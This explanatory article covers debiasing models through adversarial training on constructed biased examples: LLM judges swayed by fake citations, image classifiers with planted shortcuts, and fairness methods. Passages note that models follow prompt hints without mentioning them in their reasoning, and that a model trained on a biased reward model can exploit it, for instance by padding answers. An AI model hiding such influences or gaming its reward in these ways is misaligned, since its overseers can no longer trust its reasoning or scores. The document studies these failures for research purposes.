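# Adversarial training on constructed biased examples as a way to debias models

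## What constructed biased examples are and how models are trained on them

Adversarial training on constructed biased examples is a way to reduce bias in machine-learning models. A model is biased when its output depends systematically on a feature that is irrelevant to the task, such as the background of a photograph, the name on a job application or the length of an answer. Developers build examples in which relying on the irrelevant feature leads to the wrong output, label each one with the output the model should give, and train the model on them. Researchers have tried this on image classifiers, language models and models that grade other models' work. Much of the evidence comes from biases that the researchers planted themselves, and the main open question is how well those results carry over to bias in ordinary data.

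An LLM judge is a language model that grades or compares answers in place of a human. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on pairs of answers to questions such as what happens if you leave your phone charging past 100%. The correct answer was that nothing in particular happens. The wrong answer was that phones die, and it cited a 2021 paper by "Sokolov et al." that a language model had made up on instruction. Across 500 such pairs, Claude Opus 4.6 picked the correct answer 78.8% of the time. Gemma 4 26B, a smaller model, did so 51.0% of the time, which is about the rate expected from random guessing.

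Yin and colleagues countered the effect with prompts alone, while Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, trained the judge. Their example pairs the plain statement that 0.9 is greater than 0.11 with the reverse claim, which cites an invented reference work on "Numeric Hierarchy". To build a training pair, they take a question with a better and a worse answer from an existing dataset and keep the question and the better answer unchanged. OpenAI's GPT-4o then writes a new worse answer that reads well but contains a subtle mistake and prominently displays a citation. During training, the judge is rewarded only for choosing the sound answer.

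To catch failed constructions, GPT-4o also compares the two answers again, and the researchers discard any case where the new answer has become the better one. This removed 11.9% of the generated answers. In one discarded case, GPT-4o was asked to write an attractively formatted reply to "I want to argue with you" and produced a guide to debating that was more useful than the supposedly better reply. Two doctoral students then examined 100 of the remaining answers, across seven types of bias. The answer meant to be better was still better in 96 cases, but the intended feature was present in only 87, so a noticeable share of the training data lacks the bias it is meant to counter.

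### Cues, targets and conflicting samples

A constructed biased example is a training example built to contain a cue, which is an irrelevant feature (here, the fake citation). Its target, the output that training pushes the model towards, does not depend on the cue. In the constructed pairs, the answer with the fake citation loses, so a judge that relies on citations gets those pairs wrong, and training corrects it. If the answer with the fake citation won instead, training would teach the judge to rely on citations more.

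The remaining terms come from work on image classification. *Learning from Failure* (Nam, Cha and colleagues, 2020) describes a dataset in which only boats appear on water, so a network can do well by detecting water. Here $y$ is the correct label and $a_b$ is the attribute that tracks it, in this case the background. The dataset is biased if $H(y \mid a_b) \approx 0$, meaning that the background leaves almost no uncertainty about the label, and if a classifier can follow an unintended rule $g_b$ that uses only the background. Samples that $g_b$ classifies correctly, such as a boat at sea, are called bias-aligned, and samples it gets wrong, such as a boat on a trailer, are called bias-conflicting.

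*Diffusing DeBias* (2025) puts the share of bias-aligned examples in a typical biased dataset at 95% or more. A network that uses only the background is therefore right on at least 95% of the training examples, and its few errors do little to make it learn what a boat looks like. Most construction methods aim to supply the conflicting examples that the data lack.

A wrong answer on a conflicting sample does not prove bias, though. A judge that accepts 7 as the square root of 36 may simply be bad at arithmetic. Zhou and colleagues separate the two failures by treating a verdict as a function of three things: the quality of the answers, their irrelevant attributes, and the surrounding context. The judge is biased if the verdict changes systematically when the attributes or the context change and the quality stays fixed. If it misjudges the quality itself, they call that an error. Their measure,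 the Bias Sensitivity Rate, therefore counts only verdicts that were right to begin with:

$$\text{BSR}=\frac{\text{verdicts that are correct without the cue and wrong with it}}{\text{verdicts that are correct without the cue}}$$

Zhou and colleagues fault earlier benchmarks for mixing systematic bias with errors of understanding, including the one in *OffsetBias* (2024), which has a category for "familiar knowledge". In their example, the sentence to interpret is "I just kept the ice there", and the wrong answer reads it as the idiom about breaking the ice. They call a judge's failure here an error of understanding, which seems debatable, since a preference for familiar phrases is also systematic. But the distinction matters for interpreting Gemma's 51.0%, which is plain accuracy on pairs containing the cue, because some of the failures may come from a judge that lacks the relevant fact.

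### Four kinds of bias

The evidence covers four kinds of bias, which differ in where the cue is found. In dataset shortcuts, the cue is something that often appears alongside the labelled object, as water does with boats. *BiasAdv* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2023) uses photographs in which cats are mostly indoors and dogs are mostly outdoors, and calls the photographs that fit this pattern "bias-guiding". Texture and colour can act as cues in the same way.

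In demographic bias, the cue is a person's sex, race or name. *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* (2018) documents one source of this bias in OntoNotes, a standard collection of text for training systems to work out which words refer to the same person. Over 80% of the entities the text refers to with gendered pronouns are male, and mentions of men are more than twice as likely as mentions of women to include a job title. A system trained on this text can therefore learn to link "the doctor" to "he" by default.

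Judges have biases of their own. Zhou and colleagues list twelve, including preferences for longer answers, confident wording, attractive formatting and whichever answer comes first. Reward models, which score answers so that developers can train another model on the scores, share many of these biases. A bias in a reward model does more damage because the model being trained can learn to exploit it, for instance by padding its answers.

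The last kind is following hints in a prompt. *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (Chua, Rees et al., 2024) gives an example in which GPT-3.5 reasoned correctly that oil spills reduce the nutrients available to plants. When the prompt favoured another option, the model argued that oil breaks down and increases them. Models in these experiments rarely mention the hint in their written reasoning, so someone who read only the reasoning would miss its influence.

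### The training loop

In adversarial training, developers find or construct examples that the current model gets wrong, add them to the training data with correct targets, retrain the model, and repeat. *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021) describes one version for the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Crowdworkers write sentences while interacting with the model and earn a bonus for each one that the model misclassifies and that passes a later check. Other crowdworkers relabel the sentences and remove spam. The researchers then fine-tune the model (train it further) on all the data collected so far, and crowdworkers in the next round interact with the updated model.

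*Learning from the Worst* (2020) applied four such rounds to hate speech detection, and annotators tricked the model less often as the rounds went on. The rounds were fixing some of the model's weaknesses, at least those that these annotators knew how to look for.

The usual mathematical statement of the idea comes from work on a different problem, changes to an image that are too small for a person to see and still make a classifier fail. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as a minimum over a maximum:

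$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is an input and $y$ its correct label, both drawn from the data distribution $\mathcal{D}$, and $\theta$ denotes the model's adjustable parameters. The loss $L$ is large when the model's output is far from $y$. The change to the input is $\delta$, and $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of changes the attacker may make. The inner maximization is the attack, which finds the permitted change that makes the loss largest on each example. The outer minimization is the training, which chooses the parameters that make the average of these worst losses as small as possible. The label $y$ stays the same throughout, just as the target for a biased example does not depend on the cue.

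In the inner step for images, the attacker changes the pixels slightly in the direction that raises the loss, moves the result back into $\mathcal{S}$ if it falls outside, and repeats. The network then takes an ordinary training step on the altered image.

For debiasing, $\mathcal{S}$ in the formula is the set of edits that change the cue but not the right answer, such as a new background, another name or an added citation. A low worst-case loss then guarantees that no edit in $\mathcal{S}$ will mislead the model on the examples used to compute the loss. This guarantee doesn't extend to cues left out of $\mathcal{S}$, so the more demanding studies also test on held-out biases, which are types of cue that were absent from training.

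Words can't be changed by small amounts the way pixels can, so people who build text examples usually only roughly approximate the maximization. Zhou and colleagues, for example, pick the type of cue at random, without looking for what the judge currently gets wrong. "Adversarial" in this literature can therefore mean anything from a true search for the worst case to a fixed set of examples that are likely to be hard.

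### How the examples are built

Five ways of building samples recur:

- Swapping attributes: *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* turns male entities into female ones and the reverse, by rules drawn from crowdworkers' rewordings, and trains on the original and swapped text together, a technique that *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing* (2018) defines as counterfactual data augmentation.
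- Attacking a biased model: Lim and colleagues train an auxiliary model to rely on the cue, then alter images until that model fails.
- Searching for prompts that expose bias: *General Phrase Debiaser* (2023) looks for phrases that bring out a gap in a language model's predictions and fine-tunes the model to shrink it, while *A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models* (2026) uses the model's own completions to find demographic associations, builds prompts that differ only in the group they mention, and trains the model to predict alike across them.
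- Rewriting by a language model, as GPT-4o does for Zhou and colleagues.
- Writing by people: *Improving Adversarial Data Collection by Supporting Annotators* (2024) assembled 10,996 German examples for hate speech detection over four rounds, and found the manually written rounds more effective at equal data size, though a mix of strategies gave steadier gains.

Attacking a biased model is the closest of these to the formula above. With $\phi$ for the parameters of the auxiliary model and $\theta$ for those of the model under repair, Lim and colleagues look for the altered image $\tilde{x}$ that maximizes

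$$L(\tilde{x},y;\phi)-\lambda\,L(\tilde{x},y;\theta)$$

The first term rewards a change that makes the biased model fail. The second, weighted by $\lambda$, penalizes a change that also makes the other model fail, since such a change has probably damaged the cat and not just the living room behind it. The method depends on the auxiliary model being biased in the right way. *Diffusing DeBias* points out that even a few bias-conflicting samples in the auxiliary model's training data prevent this, because the model soon memorizes them. The paper therefore trains it only on synthetic, bias-aligned images.

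Chua and colleagues use consistency training, which doesn't require known correct answers. They first collect the model's reasoning on a question without a hint, then add a hint to the question and fine-tune the model to give the same reasoning. This reasoning can be wrong, because the model may have misunderstood the question, but the hint didn't influence it.

Their hints point to an option chosen at random, so some of them are correct. If the hints always pointed to a wrong option, a model could do well by avoiding whatever the user suggests, which would replace one bias with another. The authority test of Yin and colleagues has this problem, because every wrong answer in it has a citation and no correct answer does. A judge that rejected every answer with a citation would score 100%. When they warned Gemma about fake citations, its accuracy rose from 51.0% to 74.8%, but the test can't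 show whether Gemma judged the answers better or just distrusted all citations.

### Adversarial debiasing, a different method

An older technique has almost the same name. Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018), in *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, train two networks side by side. The predictor does the task, for example estimating from census data whether someone earns more than 50,000 dollars a year. The adversary receives the predictor's output and tries to recover a protected attribute from it, such as the person's sex. Where it succeeds, the output is leaking information about sex, and the predictor's weights $W$ change so as to stop the leak. At each step they move against

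$$\nabla_W L_P-\mathrm{proj}_{\nabla_W L_A}\nabla_W L_P-\alpha\,\nabla_W L_A$$

where $L_P$ is the predictor's loss and $L_A$ the adversary's. The first term improves the predictions. The second strips out the part of that improvement that lies along the adversary's gradient, so that better predictions do not make the adversary's task easier. The third actively raises the adversary's loss, with a strength of $\alpha$.

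On the census data, the aim was equal error rates for women and men, so the adversary was also given each person's true income bracket. The share of low earners whom the model wrongly placed in the high bracket rose from 2.5% to 6.5% among women and fell from 9.2% to 7.0% among men. The share of high earners it missed stayed at about 45% for women and rose from 36.7% to 43.5% for men. Some of the equality therefore came from extra mistakes, and overall accuracy fell from 86.0% to 84.5%. Zhang and colleagues call the training "hard to get right and often touchy". *Diverse Adversaries for Mitigating Bias in Training* (2021), which works with later versions whose adversary takes the predictor's internal representations as input, still describes the existing techniques as a partial remedy and often unstable.

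The names are easy to confuse because Zhang and colleagues also use the term "adversarial training", and both methods set a minimization against a maximization. In the method of Mądry and colleagues, the adversary alters inputs, and the model trains on the altered examples. In adversarial debiasing, the adversary is a network that takes the model's outputs as its input. The training examples stay the same, and the developer must know or infer the protected attribute for each of them.

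Adversarial debiasing and training on attribute-swapped copies can even conflict. In a toy experiment, Zhang and colleagues generated data in which membership of a group, $r = 0$ or $r = 1$, influences both the outcome and a measurement $u$. Ordinary training produced roughly $\sigma(0.7u+0.7r)$, where $\sigma$ converts a number into a probability. Adversarial debiasing produced $\sigma(0.6u-0.6r+0.6)$. The negative weight on $r$ cancels what $u$ reveals about the group, so the predictions as a whole are independent of group membership. But for a single person with $u=0$, changing only $r$ from 0 to 1 lowers the predicted probability from about 65% to 50%. Training on attribute-swapped copies would push the model to make the same prediction for that person with either value of $r$.

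## When theory says the training should remove a bias

The case for training on constructed examples is statistical. A model uses a cue because it predicts the target in the training data, so the model should stop using the cue once it no longer predicts the target. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Making Bias Non-Predictive*, apply this argument to reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards. If a hint in the prompt predicts the correct answer even weakly, following it can increase the model's reward. They therefore make the hint point to the correct answer in half of the training questions and a wrong one in the other half.

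A hint should be right half of the time only when there are two options. With four, following a hint that is right half of the time beats random guessing, so the hint must be right a quarter of the time to be useless. Pointing the hint at a random option, as Chua and colleagues do, gives the right rate for any number of options.

### A worked example

Take $N$ training examples, half of them in each of two classes. Every example has a cue $c$ and a task signal $s$, each of which points to one class (+1) or the other (−1). With the photographs of boats, the cue would be the water and the signal whatever the network can make out of the hull. The cue points to the correct class in 95% of the examples and the signal in 80%. Given the label, the two are independent, so whether the cue is right reveals nothing about whether the signal is. The best possible prediction then adds up two weights:

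$$\ln\frac{P(y=+1\mid c,s)}{P(y=-1\mid c,s)}=w_c\,c+w_s\,s,\qquad w_c=\ln\frac{0.95}{0.05}\approx 2.94,\qquad w_s=\ln\frac{0.80}{0.20}\approx 1.39$$

When cue and signal disagree, the model gives the cue's side a probability of 83%, so its answer always follows the cue.

Adversarial training then adds constructed samples in which the cue always points to the wrong class, while the signal is still right in 80% of them. After $0.9N$ such samples, the cue is right in $0.95N$ of $1.9N$ cases, or half, so its weight is $\ln 1=0$.

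| Conflicting samples added | Cue is right in | Weight of cue | Probability given to the signal's side when the cue agrees | The same when the cue disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 95% | 2.94 | 99% | 17% |
| 0.19N | 80% | 1.39 | 94% | 50% |
| 0.9N | 50% | 0 | 80% | 80% |
| 2N | 32% | −0.77 | 65% | 90% |

The model's decisions change well before training removes the bias from its weights. Just past $0.19N$ added samples, the model follows the signal whenever the cue disagrees with it, so a test that counts only final answers would find no bias, although the cue still changes the model's confidence a lot. At $2N$, training has overcorrected, and the model is more confident when the cue and signal disagree than when they agree. Past $3.75N$, it would answer against the cue even when the signal agrees with the cue. Wang, Zhao and colleagues saw this kind of reversal when they trained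 only on wrong hints, which made the model less reliable on questions where the hint was right.

Removing the cue also lowers accuracy on data like the original, from 95% to 80%, because the cue was informative there. On conflicting examples, accuracy rises from 0% to 80%. Whether removing the cue is worthwhile depends on where the model will be used. *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (2020) proves, for linear models, that no measure computed only from the cue and the target can guarantee that removing the cue lowers the error. Even full independence of cue and target in both training and test data does not guarantee this.

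### What the argument assumes

The example assumes that editing leaves the task signal intact. If the edits destroyed it in all $0.9N$ constructed samples, the signal would be right only half of the time there and 66% of the time in the combined data. Its weight, estimated on its own, would fall from 1.39 to 0.65, leaving the model with much less signal to use in place of the cue.

A less obvious assumption is that the learner can't tell constructed samples from natural ones. The cue is right in 95% of the natural samples and none of the constructed ones, so its accuracy is 50% only across the two combined. If the constructed samples share a mark, such as the prose style of the language model that wrote them, the best predictor follows the cue when the mark is missing and predicts the opposite when it is present. In ordinary use the mark is missing, so the cue would keep its full weight of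 2.94. The example also assumes that every sample contains a cue, which is unrealistic for something as rare as a fake citation.

In reinforcement learning, the rewards have to be balanced as well as the data. Wang, Zhao and colleagues give 1 point for a correct answer. When the hint is wrong, they add a bonus $\gamma_1$ for answering correctly and subtract $\gamma_1$ for following the hint. When the hint is right, they subtract $\gamma_2$ for rejecting it. They conclude that the best policy must ignore the hint. But a model that has no idea which of two options is correct earns $\tfrac12(1-\gamma_1)$ on average by following the hint and $\tfrac12(1+\gamma_1-\gamma_2)$ by opposing it. These are equal only if $\gamma_2=2\gamma_1$. With any other values, the hint predicts reward again, and an unsure model gains by favoring or opposing the hint.

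The remaining assumptions concern how cue, signal and label are related. Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, give a sufficient condition for balancing to work. In the balanced data, the part of the input that the cue does not affect must be independent of the cue given the label, and it must contain everything in the input that helps predict the label. The ideal model is then as accurate as possible, and its average loss stays the same however the link between cue and label shifts.

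They tested this on images of handwritten digits. The task was to tell small digits from large ones, and a strip of red or blue noise at the top served as the cue. A network trained on data in which colour and label were strongly linked reached 93.7% accuracy on similar data, but only 71.7% where colour was uninformative and 38.0% in the worst combination of label and colour. Balancing worked in this case, which the theory covers. Accuracy afterwards was 88.0%, and 83.6% in the worst combination.

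Balancing stopped working when Schrouff and colleagues added a second cue, a green cross whose position also tracked the label, and balanced only the first. Accuracy dropped to 64.7% on examples where neither cue was informative, with 55.5% in the worst group. Balancing every known cue separately would not be enough either, because combinations of cues can still predict the label. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (2022) shows this with a toy vocabulary of four words, "good", "bad", "not" and "very". Even when no single word predicts whether a phrase is positive, a model can fit the training set perfectly by memorizing pairs of words. Constructing an example can also change a cue by accident. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) therefore adds pairs of answers labelled as ties, so that a reward model learns to ignore these changes.

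A single visible feature can also depend on both the cue and the label. In another version of the digit task, the strip was one colour if either the label or a hidden attribute was 1, and another colour only if both were 0. Even if the attribute is perfectly balanced against the label, the second colour still guarantees that the label is 0. The trained network scored 90.3% on data like its training data and about 0% in the worst group. Training with an added penalty helped. The penalty pushes the model's outputs to be independent of the attribute given the label.

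Whether the training should remove a bias also depends on the direction of cause and effect. A digit determines what its image looks like, whereas the text of a product review determines whether readers find it helpful. In tasks like the review one, if the label and the cue share a hidden cause, selecting samples to balance label and cue creates a new link between the cue and the clean part of the text. Schrouff and colleagues trained a model on Amazon reviews with an artificial cue added to common words. Its accuracy was 57.4% with balancing, against 65.8% for a model trained without balancing, but this comparison exaggerates the loss because the unbalanced model was tested where the cue still helped. Where the cue was uninformative, the balanced model did slightly better, at 58.3% against 55.8%.

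All of this describes the ideal predictor, which training may not reach. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) analyses a network trained by stochastic gradient descent, the standard procedure, and proves that the cue inevitably dominates when its correlation with the label is as strong as possible. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) found that balanced training data need not remove a cue from a language model's internal representation, even if the final answers depend on it less. Schrouff and colleagues studied the detection of blond hair in photographs of celebrities, with perceived gender as the cue. Balancing raised accuracy in the worst group from 31.4% to 67.4%. Starting from a network already trained on a large image collection brought it to 72.6%, still well below the overall accuracy of 87.4%. Their further tests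 pointed to another cue, which they had not balanced.

### The worst-case version for fairness

In the worked example, the weight on the cue depends on how many conflicting samples the developer adds. With an adversary, the developer doesn't have to choose that number. The adversary can set the cue to either value on every example, and the model trains on whichever value gives the higher loss. Any nonzero weight on the cue lets the adversary raise the loss, so the best weight is exactly zero and the model cannot overshoot.

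*Training individually fair ML models with Sensitive Subspace Robustness* (Yurochkin, Bower and Sun, 2019) applies this idea to individual fairness, which requires a model to treat two people alike if they differ only in a sensitive attribute such as sex or race. The approach is modeled on field experiments in which researchers send employers identical résumés under different names. Deleting the sensitive attribute from the data does little if other features reveal it, as occupation and marital status can reveal sex in a census record.

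They find these traces in two ways. If the attribute is known for some of the people, they fit a regression that predicts it from the other features. The coefficients form a direction in the input space, and moving a record along it makes the record look more like a man's or a woman's. For the census data, the sensitive subspace consists of this direction for sex together with the columns for sex and race themselves. If the attribute is unknown, they start from examples that a model ought to treat alike. For a classifier that rates words as positive or negative, they use about 11,000 baby names registered in New York City, each represented by 300 numbers. The sensitive subspace consists of the 50 directions in which the names vary most.

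The adversary may move an input freely within this subspace. Movement in any other direction costs it something, and it may never change the label. With $\Pi$ for the projection onto the sensitive subspace, the distance between two inputs is

$$d(x,x')=\lVert (I-\Pi)(x-x')\rVert$$

so two records that differ only in sensitive directions are at distance zero. Training then solves

$$\min_{\theta}\;\sup_{P:\,W(P,P_n)\le\epsilon}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[\ell((x,y),\theta)\big]$$

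where $P_n$ is the training data, $\ell$ is the loss, and $W(P,P_n)$ is the average cost, in squared distance, of moving the training data until they form the new dataset $P$. The budget $\epsilon$ applies to the whole dataset, so the adversary can spend more of it on some people than on others. In practice, the algorithm replaces each training input $x_i$ with the $x$ that maximizes $\ell((x,y_i),\theta)-\lambda\,d(x,x_i)^2$ and takes an ordinary training step on the result. The price $\lambda$ goes up whenever the adversary exceeds its budget.

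The guarantee bounds the gap between the worst-case loss and the ordinary average loss on new data from the same source. If some model of the chosen type has a worst-case loss of at most $\delta^*$, then with high probability the gap for the trained model is at most $\delta^*+2\delta_n$. $\delta_n$ shrinks as the training set grows, except for a part that reflects errors in the estimated sensitive directions. More data of the same kind will not help with a direction the developers missed. The guarantee also concerns an average over people, and the loss is measured against the recorded labels, so any prejudice already in those labels remains.

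One of the proof's assumptions is that the loss changes by no more than a constant times the distance $d$. If movement along the sensitive directions adds no distance, only a model already unaffected by such movement can satisfy this. Strictly, then, the result applies when the movement adds a small but nonzero distance.

In the experiments, the method cut the gap in sentiment scores between names typical of white and of Black Americans from 7.01 to 0.30, while accuracy fell from 95% to 94%. A variant that used the test names themselves as the sensitive directions reduced the gap further, to 0.11. But it did worse on a comparison without names, between "Let's go get Italian food" and the same sentence with "Mexican". It left a gap of 1.11 there, compared with 0.23 for the version trained on baby names and 4.10 with no treatment. Yurochkin and colleagues call this "fairness over-fitting",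 and it is a small example of the held-out bias problem.

On the census data, the researchers copied each record and changed only "husband" to "wife" or the reverse. The adversarially trained network's prediction stayed the same for 93.4% of the records, against 84.8% for an ordinary network. With the adversarial debiasing of Zhang and colleagues, it stayed the same for 80.7%, fewer than with the ordinary network, as one would expect from a method that equalizes groups and not individuals. Adversarial training also lowered balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for high and low earners, from 82.9% to 78.9%.

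### Features that nobody edited

Every guarantee so far covers only the features that someone balanced or that the adversary could change. Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, show that leaving features out can do harm. In the data they study, people edit the relevant words so that the correct label changes, unlike in the attribute-swapped copies described earlier. For example, given a picture caption about two children eating pizza, "the children are eating something" is true, and an annotator makes it false by changing "eating" to "drinking".

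In such a pair, only the verb changes and the label flips. The unedited words therefore stop predicting the label, by the same arithmetic that took the cue's weight to zero. This is desirable for cues, but it also happens to useful words. A model trained on these pairs may learn to rely only on verbs and then miss the error when "two children" becomes "three children".

Joshi and He prove that, in a simple linear model, editing only some of the useful features can lead to worse performance than no augmentation. This happens when the edited features' share $a$ of the useful signal's squared strength is below a threshold. They report a threshold of about 0.767, but solving the setup as they state it gives 0.5, since the error is $(1-a)/(2(1+a))$ with incomplete edits and $1/6$ without augmentation. With either threshold, an annotator who always makes the same kind of edit can make the model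 worse.

Their experiments show the effect on real text. They trained a language model to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using 1,400 examples each time. When the edits in the training data only inserted words, the model scored 79.3% on new insertions but 55.0% on examples edited by changing a negation. A model trained on the same amount of ordinary data scored 69.3% on the negation examples. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) had already reported that adding edited examples was no better than adding a similar number of ordinary ones. Joshi and He suggest more varied editing, and in their tests accuracy on data from another source rose with the number of edit types.

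### When adversarial training makes the bias worse

Adversarial training in its original form, against tiny changes to an image, can strengthen a model's reliance on a cue. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, prove this for linear regression. With weights $\theta$ and an attacker whose budget is $\epsilon$, the worst-case loss equals

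$$c_2\,\sigma_\theta^2+\big(c_1\sigma_\theta+\epsilon\lVert\theta\rVert_q\big)^2$$

where $\sigma_\theta^2$ is the squared error without an attack and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are constants. Training against the attacker thus amounts to a penalty on the size of the weights, and how one measures that size depends on how one limits the attack.

Suppose the model can replace a weight of 1 on a useful feature with 0.5 on that feature and 0.5 on a cue that closely tracks it. If the limit is on the Euclidean length of the attacker's change (the $\ell_2$ norm), the penalty uses the Euclidean length of the weights, which falls from 1 to 0.71. If the limit is on the sum of the changes ($\ell_1$), the penalty uses the largest weight, which falls to 0.5. In both cases, spreading weight onto the cue lowers the penalty because the attacker has to divide a limited change between the two features. If the limit is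 on the largest change to any single feature ($\ell_\infty$), the penalty uses the sum of the weights, which stays at 1, so spreading the weight doesn't help. The exception is a cue with a larger numerical scale than the useful features, because a small weight on it has a large effect on the output.

Moayeri and colleagues checked the prediction on 20 adversarially trained image classifiers. They compared accuracy on objects pasted onto backgrounds from the same class with accuracy on objects pasted onto random backgrounds. Nine of the ten $\ell_2$ models, but only five of the ten $\ell_\infty$ models, lost more accuracy on random backgrounds than ordinary models did. One $\ell_2$ network's accuracy fell by 18.9% in relative terms, compared with 9.7% for its ordinary counterpart.

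This doesn't refute training on examples with an edited cue, because the attacker here makes small changes to any pixel and can't replace a whole background. Nothing in the training therefore makes the background less predictive. Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, add that $\ell_\infty$ training can reduce reliance on a cue. In their analysis, this happens when the bias is moderate, or when it is strong but the useful feature separates the classes more cleanly than the cue does. Their evidence comes from linear classifiers on synthetic data. They note that separability is hard to measure in real images, so a developer would struggle to know which case applies. *Training on Plausible Counterfactuals Removes Spurious Correlations* (2025) replaces the tiny changes with realistic ones that still flip a classifier's decision,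 and reports less reliance on cues.

Adversarial training can also widen the gap in error between easy and hard classes. In *To be Robust or to be Fair*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020) consider two equally sized classes, one of them more spread out and therefore harder. Training against an attacker with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of $\epsilon$ has the same effect as moving the centres of both classes closer together by $\epsilon$ per feature. This shifts the best boundary towards the harder class, raising the error there and lowering it in the easier class.

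On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the error on unaltered images rose from 11.3% to 34.8% for cats and from 1.8% to 6.1% for cars. Unlike in the theorem, both classes got worse, but the increase was much larger for cats. Cats also gained less protection, with attacks still succeeding on 82.7% of cat images and 34.3% of car images. These are classes of object, and the theorem would apply to demographic groups only if group membership were the label.

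Later work treats the gap as fixable. *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (2025) attributes it to averaging the loss over all classes equally, and gives the classes different weights. It argues that some classes are closer together than others. Cats, for example, resemble dogs, birds and deer much more than they resemble cars or trucks. *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2025) changes the targets, which are probabilities spread over several classes. It proves, under simplifying assumptions, that the gap narrows when targets are more concentrated for hard classes and more spread out for easy ones. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) limits the influence of hard examples during training. Robustness on CIFAR-10 rose for the five hard classes as well as the five easy ones.

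## Experiments with planted shortcuts in image classifiers

Researchers often plant the bias themselves to see how real networks respond to this kind of training. They build a dataset in which almost every training image contains a cue that matches its class, then test the network on images where the cue and class no longer match. In Colored MNIST, most images of each handwritten digit share a colour, and in Corrupted CIFAR-10, most photographs of each kind of object share a type of distortion.

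Other datasets plant a shortcut by selecting real photographs. BFFHQ has 19,200 training photographs of faces, and the task is to tell young people from old ones. In 99.5% of the photographs, the person is a young woman or an old man. The other 96 show young men or old women.

An unbiased test set contains every combination of class and cue equally often. With ten classes, a network that used only the cue would be right 10% of the time, no better than guessing. Some studies also report accuracy on only the images whose cue conflicts with their class, where such a network would always be wrong.

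Because the researchers control the cue, they can measure how much it lowers accuracy by training the same network without it. When colour matched the digit in 99% of the training images, Nam and colleagues measured 50.3% accuracy on the unbiased test set, against 96.4% after training on unbiased data. For distorted objects, the figures were 22.7% and 80.0%. When they reversed the roles, so that the network had to name the colour and the digit was the cue, accuracy stayed at almost 100%. They conclude that a correlation does harm only when the cue is easier to learn than the task.

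These experiments can't show how often ordinary datasets contain cues this easy to learn and this closely tied to the class. Later work has found that the benchmarks exaggerate bias.

### Learning from Failure, the base method

Nam and colleagues noticed that networks fit the bias-aligned images first. The loss on conflicting images rises early in training and starts to fall only once the loss on aligned images is close to zero. Learning from Failure uses this delay to find conflicting images without labels for the cue.

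"Learning from Failure" trains two networks at the same time, one of them deliberately biased. The biased network uses the loss $(1-p^q)/q$, where $p$ is the probability it gives to the correct class and $q$ is a setting between 0 and 1. The gradient of this loss is the ordinary gradient multiplied by $p^q$. With $q=0.7$, the multiplier is 0.93 for an image whose correct class gets a probability of 90%, but only 0.20 for one whose correct class gets 10%. The network therefore keeps learning from images where the planted cue predicts the correct class and learns little from the rest.

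The main network trains on the same images, each with the weight

$$w(x)=\frac{L_{\text{biased}}(x)}{L_{\text{biased}}(x)+L_{\text{main}}(x)}$$

An image that is hard only for the biased network gets a weight close to 1. With 99.5% of the training images aligned, this weighting raised accuracy from 35.3% to 63.4% on the digits and from 17.9% to 31.7% on the objects. Group DRO, which concentrates on the group with the highest loss, reached 59.7% and 29.3%, even though it needs a label for the cue on every training image.

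However, reweighting adds no new images, and a network can memorize 96 faces. When Lim and colleagues ran Learning from Failure on BFFHQ, accuracy on conflicting faces rose from 54.1% to 63.0%, but average accuracy fell from 76.7% to 75.2%. Since half of the test faces are aligned, accuracy on aligned faces must have dropped from about 99% to 87%.

### BiasAdv step by step

BiasAdv, which Lim and colleagues published in 2023, supplies extra conflicting images by attacking the biased network. In the version for ordinary training, Lim and colleagues repeat these steps for every batch of images:

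1. They alter each image in a few small steps to raise the objective given earlier, $L(\tilde{x},y;\phi)-\lambda L(\tilde{x},y;\theta)$, which fools the auxiliary network $\phi$ and spares the main network $\theta$.
2. They update the auxiliary network on the unaltered images, using the loss from Learning from Failure that favours easy images.
3. They update the main network on both versions of each image, with the original label for both. A setting $\beta$ controls how much the altered version counts.

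The setting $\lambda$ is usually 0.5 or 1. When Lim and colleagues combine the method with Learning from Failure, the original image has weight $w$ and the altered one $\beta(1-w)$. The thousands of aligned faces that Learning from Failure would almost ignore therefore get high weights in their altered form and contribute to training again.

In one example from Lim and colleagues, the auxiliary network rated a face as 99% likely to be old before the attack and 99% likely to be young after it. The main network's estimate for "old" fell only from 99% to 97%. To a person, the altered photograph looks almost the same as the original, so it is odd to call it a picture of an old woman. Lim and colleagues defend the description with a plot of the main network's internal features, where the altered images lie among the real conflicting ones. But the plot reduces many dimensions to two, so it is fairly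 weak evidence.

Zhang and Sang (2020), in *Towards Accuracy-Fairness Paradox*, slightly altered photographs until a gender classifier gave the wrong answer, then trained a new classifier only on these images, with the wrong answers as labels. The new classifier was right on 55.6% of ordinary photographs, compared with 5.7% for one trained on unaltered photographs with swapped labels. The nearly invisible changes therefore contain information about gender that carries over to real faces. When the altered images came from an attack on a more robust gender classifier, the new classifier's accuracy on ordinary photographs rose to 89.1%.

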